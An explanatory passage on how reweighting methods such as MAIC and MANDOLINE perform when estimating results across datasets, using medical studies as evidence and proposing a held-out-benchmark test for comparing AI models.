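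These intervals allow only for chance, not for hidden differences between patients or differences in how each database records strokes. The British records came from family doctors, who may not record a stroke in a patient who dies, so the researchers also counted deaths. Comparing databases that record strokes differently is like comparing AI models scored by different graders.

A larger study, *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023), gave mixed results. It used five US databases of people taking medication for depression, each covering between 205,789 and 3.3 million people. The researchers trained models on each database to predict five problems, such as seizures and fractures, and estimated how well each model would work on the other four databases. Some models used only age and sex, and others also used 84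 facts about medical history.

For most of the larger models, reweighting brought the estimate closer to the true AUC. For the models with only age and sex, it sometimes made the estimate less accurate than no adjustment. In some of these cases, the software had given no estimate for the larger model because the two groups of patients seemed not to overlap, a problem that didn't show up with age and sex alone. A developer that matches a short profile could likewise pass every check and get a figure less accurate than its raw score.

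The results leave out pairs of databases that failed the overlap checks. One database, for example, had almost no patients under 20, while in another they made up 30%. Leaving out such pairs also makes the method look more accurate than it would be if researchers used it everywhere, so the results apply only to developers who run these checks and go without an estimate when a pair fails.

### Why benchmarks are a harder case

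In the simulations and the US study, the summaries described patients who developed the condition separately from those who didn't. A hospital can publish such summaries without running the prediction model, and they contain a lot of information about how often the model's predictions would be right. In the simulations, one characteristic had only a fifth as much effect on the outcome in the second group as in the first. Reweighting could capture some of that change because the averages were split by outcome.

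The equivalent for an AI developer would be a summary of which of the rival's tasks its own model solves. Nobody has that summary, because the model has never attempted those tasks, so reweighting can't detect this kind of change.

The outcome data may also explain the study's best result, which was that El-Hay and colleagues' estimates of the *Brier score* were very accurate even for the models with only age and sex. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. When a condition is rare, this score depends mostly on how rare it is. A model that gives everyone a 1% risk scores 0.0099 if 1% of patients develop the condition, and one that gives everyone a 3% risk scores 0.0291 if 3% do. A summary that includes the rate therefore provides most of the information needed to estimate the score. For a benchmark, the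 corresponding rate is the model's own score, which is what MAIC is used to estimate.

The US study had two other advantages. All five databases used the same format, so "a history of hypertension" meant the same thing in each, whereas two AI developers may define "a long task" differently. The databases were also very large, so chance error was likely to be smaller than with a set of 1,000 tasks.

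### Reweighting test sets for AI models

Researchers have also tested this kind of weighting on AI models, though on much simpler ones than today's. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for predicting how well a model that classifies images or text will do on new data. The user writes yes-or-no rules, called slicing functions, that check each example for a property, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The method then reweights the examples the model has already been tested on, so that each property is as common among them as in the new data.

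If the rules make no mistakes, Mandoline chooses the coefficients a that maximise:

a·m − log Σ exp(a·xᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the properties of example i and m for their averages in the new data. This expression is the negative logarithm of Q, the function MAIC minimises, so the two methods give the same weights. Mandoline's results are therefore evidence about how well MAIC's weights work on AI models.

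| Test | Difference between the two sets | Average error, unweighted | Average error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: classifying faces as male or female | Blurry photos rise from 1% to 30% | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| CivilComments: detecting toxic comments | Different mix of groups mentioned, such as women | 1.6 points | 0.1 points |
| SNLI to MNLI: judging whether one sentence follows from another | A separate benchmark with more varied text | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |

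In the first two tests, the researchers created the difference by changing the mix of examples, so the recorded properties explained all of it. In the third, which is more like a comparison between two developers' benchmarks, reweighting removed only about 40% of the average error. It helped more with the worst case, where the error fell from 15.6 points to 5.9.

Even that result depended on information that a developer using MAIC doesn't have. The properties in the third test were each model's answer and how uncertain it was, so Chen and colleagues had to run every model on the new items. Their method was for cases where only the correct answers are missing, but in a MAIC the items are missing too.

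In the third test, the estimates were also used to rank eight models. They put 25 of the 28 pairs in the right order, a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.786 with the true order. All three mistakes were among the top three models, which the estimates put in exactly the reverse order. The true scores of these three were within about 1 point of each other. The method therefore failed at the comparison developers usually want to make, between top models with similar scores.

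The choice of properties mattered even more than the weighting. In another test, the new data came from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because it reuses the same words. With only a rule for reused words, Mandoline's estimates were off by 16.9 points on average, and someone without the true scores would not have known. Adding three more kinds of rule reduced the error to 11.8, then 6.9, then 5.9 points. The error fell to 0.6 points when the researchers added a property based on a program trained to tell the two datasets apart, but training that program requires the new items themselves.

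Chen and colleagues also estimated how well models for judging film reviews would do on other texts. The average error was 0.2 points on Amazon reviews, 3.8 on Yelp reviews and 4.7 on Sentiment140, a collection of Twitter posts. Some models' accuracy had dropped by as much as 23 points, so these estimates were still a large improvement on assuming no drop. But errors as large as those on Yelp and Sentiment140 would make the method too imprecise to settle a 4-point lead like the one in the invented example.

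### Drug comparisons with a known answer

In 2017, Phillippo and colleagues described MAIC as "largely untested" despite its growing popularity. Direct trials that could test it are often missing. *Trends in NICE technology appraisals of non-small cell lung cancer drugs* reviewed 30 decisions by NICE, the body that assesses drugs for the health service in England. Only 24 of the 53 comparison treatments in those decisions had featured in a direct trial. Companies submitted indirect comparisons in 22 of the 30 cases and increasingly used MAIC from 2016.

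In *Review of Population-Adjusted Indirect Treatment Comparison Methods in NICE Non-Oncology Appraisals*, Divya, Bhatnagar and colleagues say that population-adjusted methods are often used for cancer drugs partly because of trials that give every patient the new drug and so allow only an unanchored comparison.

A later trial that compared the same two drugs directly would be a good test of a MAIC. But if the trial recruited a different mix of patients, a different result would not prove that the MAIC was wrong about its own target population.

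Another check is to compare two groups that should have the same results. Cheng and colleagues did this with boys who had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys muscle. They compared 152 boys from a study that only observed patients with 90 who had received a placebo in a drug trial. Neither group had received the trial drug, so an accurate comparison should find little or no difference between them.

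Before adjustment, the odds of a marked decline in movement were 42% lower in the observed group (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.99). After matching on seven characteristics, including age and walking distance, the odds ratio was 1.14 (0.64 to 2.04), which is consistent with no difference. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only observed patients who would have qualified for the trial, the odds ratio was 1.78 before matching and 1.42 after.

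In both versions, MAIC moved the result closer to the expected answer, but the remaining error could be large. If half of the placebo group had declined, an odds ratio of 1.14 would mean a difference of 3 percentage points, and an odds ratio of 1.42 would mean a difference of 9 points. The intervals are also too wide to show that the groups were equivalent. Two of the three authors worked for Analysis Group, which helped develop MAIC.

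A developer can run the same kind of test with a reference model. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing the difference that remains after matching by its standard error and treating a result above 1.96 as a sign that an assumption has failed. In the invented example, the reference model's remaining gap is 6 points with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the result is 2.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. A result below 1.96 would not prove that the comparison is sound, because a hidden difference might affect the developer's model but not the reference model.

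In simulations, researchers know the true answer because they set it. Cheng and colleagues simulated trials in which the formula for the weights was correct and the analyst had recorded every relevant characteristic. The table shows the average error of unanchored MAIC as a percentage of the true difference in log odds when the two trials had moderately different patients.

| Patients per group | 5 characteristics matched | 15 characteristics matched |
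|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 322% |
| 50 | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% |
| 250 | 2% | 1% |
| 500 | 1% | 1% |

The average error of matching-adjusted indirect comparison (MAIC) was small with 100 or more patients per group, even when matching on 15 characteristics, but with 25 patients per group the method could fail completely. When the effective sample size was no larger than the number of characteristics, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 68% to 88% of the time. A developer with a few dozen expensive agent tasks should therefore match on very few characteristics or not use MAIC.

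Most developers' benchmarks are large enough to avoid this problem, so missing characteristics are a bigger concern. In *The Effects of Model Misspecification in Unanchored Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparison*, Hatswell, Freemantle and Baio simulated a cancer trial and an older comparison group with less favourable characteristics, then broke MAIC's assumptions in various ways. Its estimates became less precise when the two groups overlapped poorly or when the matched characteristics said little about patients' outcomes. They became biased only when the matching left out important characteristics, although in the simulations by Sheng and colleagues, using the wrong formula for the weights also caused bias.

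Hatswell and colleagues also compared MAIC with ordinary weighting that used full records from both groups. The two gave similar results in most situations, although MAIC's errors were slightly larger and it was more likely to exaggerate an existing bias. A competitor's full list of item characteristics may therefore improve a comparison less than one important characteristic missing from the profile.

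### A test for AI benchmarks

Researchers could test MAIC on modern AI models much more easily than on drugs. They could take benchmarks that many models have already attempted, pretend that one of them is private, and see how well MAIC predicts the hidden results:

1. Collect item-level results for, say, 20 models on the same six benchmarks, run with the same set-up. The OpenEval archive is one place to look.
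2. Label every item with the same characteristics, without looking at the results.
3. Hide one benchmark, keeping only its profile and each model's overall score.
4. Treat one model as the developer's own. Reweight its results on a second benchmark to match the hidden one's profile, and calculate its adjusted score.
5. Compare this prediction with the model's real score on the hidden benchmark.
6. Treat each of the other 19 models as the rival in turn, and check whether MAIC picks the right winner.
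7. Repeat for every model and every pair of benchmarks.

If MAIC predicts that a model will score 66% on the hidden benchmark but it actually scores 61%, the error reverses the result against a rival that scored 62%. The model was predicted to lead by 4 points but trails by 1. The same 5-point error wouldn't change the winner against a rival that scored 50%, because the model would still lead by 11 points instead of the predicted 16.

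The share of correct winners therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers include. The next table shows how often MAIC would be right if its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero:

| True lead | Standard deviation of errors: 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 84% | 66% | 58% |
| 4 points | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| 10 points | Over 99% | 98% | 84% |

MAIC could be right 95% of the time in a test that paired many strong models with weak ones, even if it did little better than chance on close contests. Researchers should report the results separately for each size of predicted lead. A customer who reads that one model leads by 4 points after adjustment could then look up how often leads of that size turned out to be real.

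The test should also include simpler methods. If comparing unadjusted scores identifies the better model as often as MAIC does, MAIC isn't worth the effort. If anchored MAIC does much better than unanchored MAIC, developers would have a strong reason to ask competitors for a reference model's score.

Twenty models and six benchmarks would give 600 predicted scores and 11,400 comparisons between models. These provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because they all depend on the same six benchmarks. The researchers should calculate a margin of error by leaving out each benchmark in turn and checking how much the results change.

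The test needs benchmarks from different teams, including some whose creators removed the questions that earlier models could answer. Two random halves of one benchmark would make the test far too easy, and so would two halves that differ only in a recorded characteristic, such as how blurry the photos are. Someone other than the analyst should hold the hidden results, so that the analyst can't adjust the list of characteristics until the predictions fit.

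Earlier studies have done parts of this test. Chen and colleagues ranked eight models on a second benchmark, but they used the models' own answers to its items. Zhou and colleagues predicted success on held-out benchmarks from ratings of every item instead of a profile of each benchmark. Researchers could average those ratings over each held-out benchmark to get a profile with 18 characteristics, and then use it for the test without running the models again.
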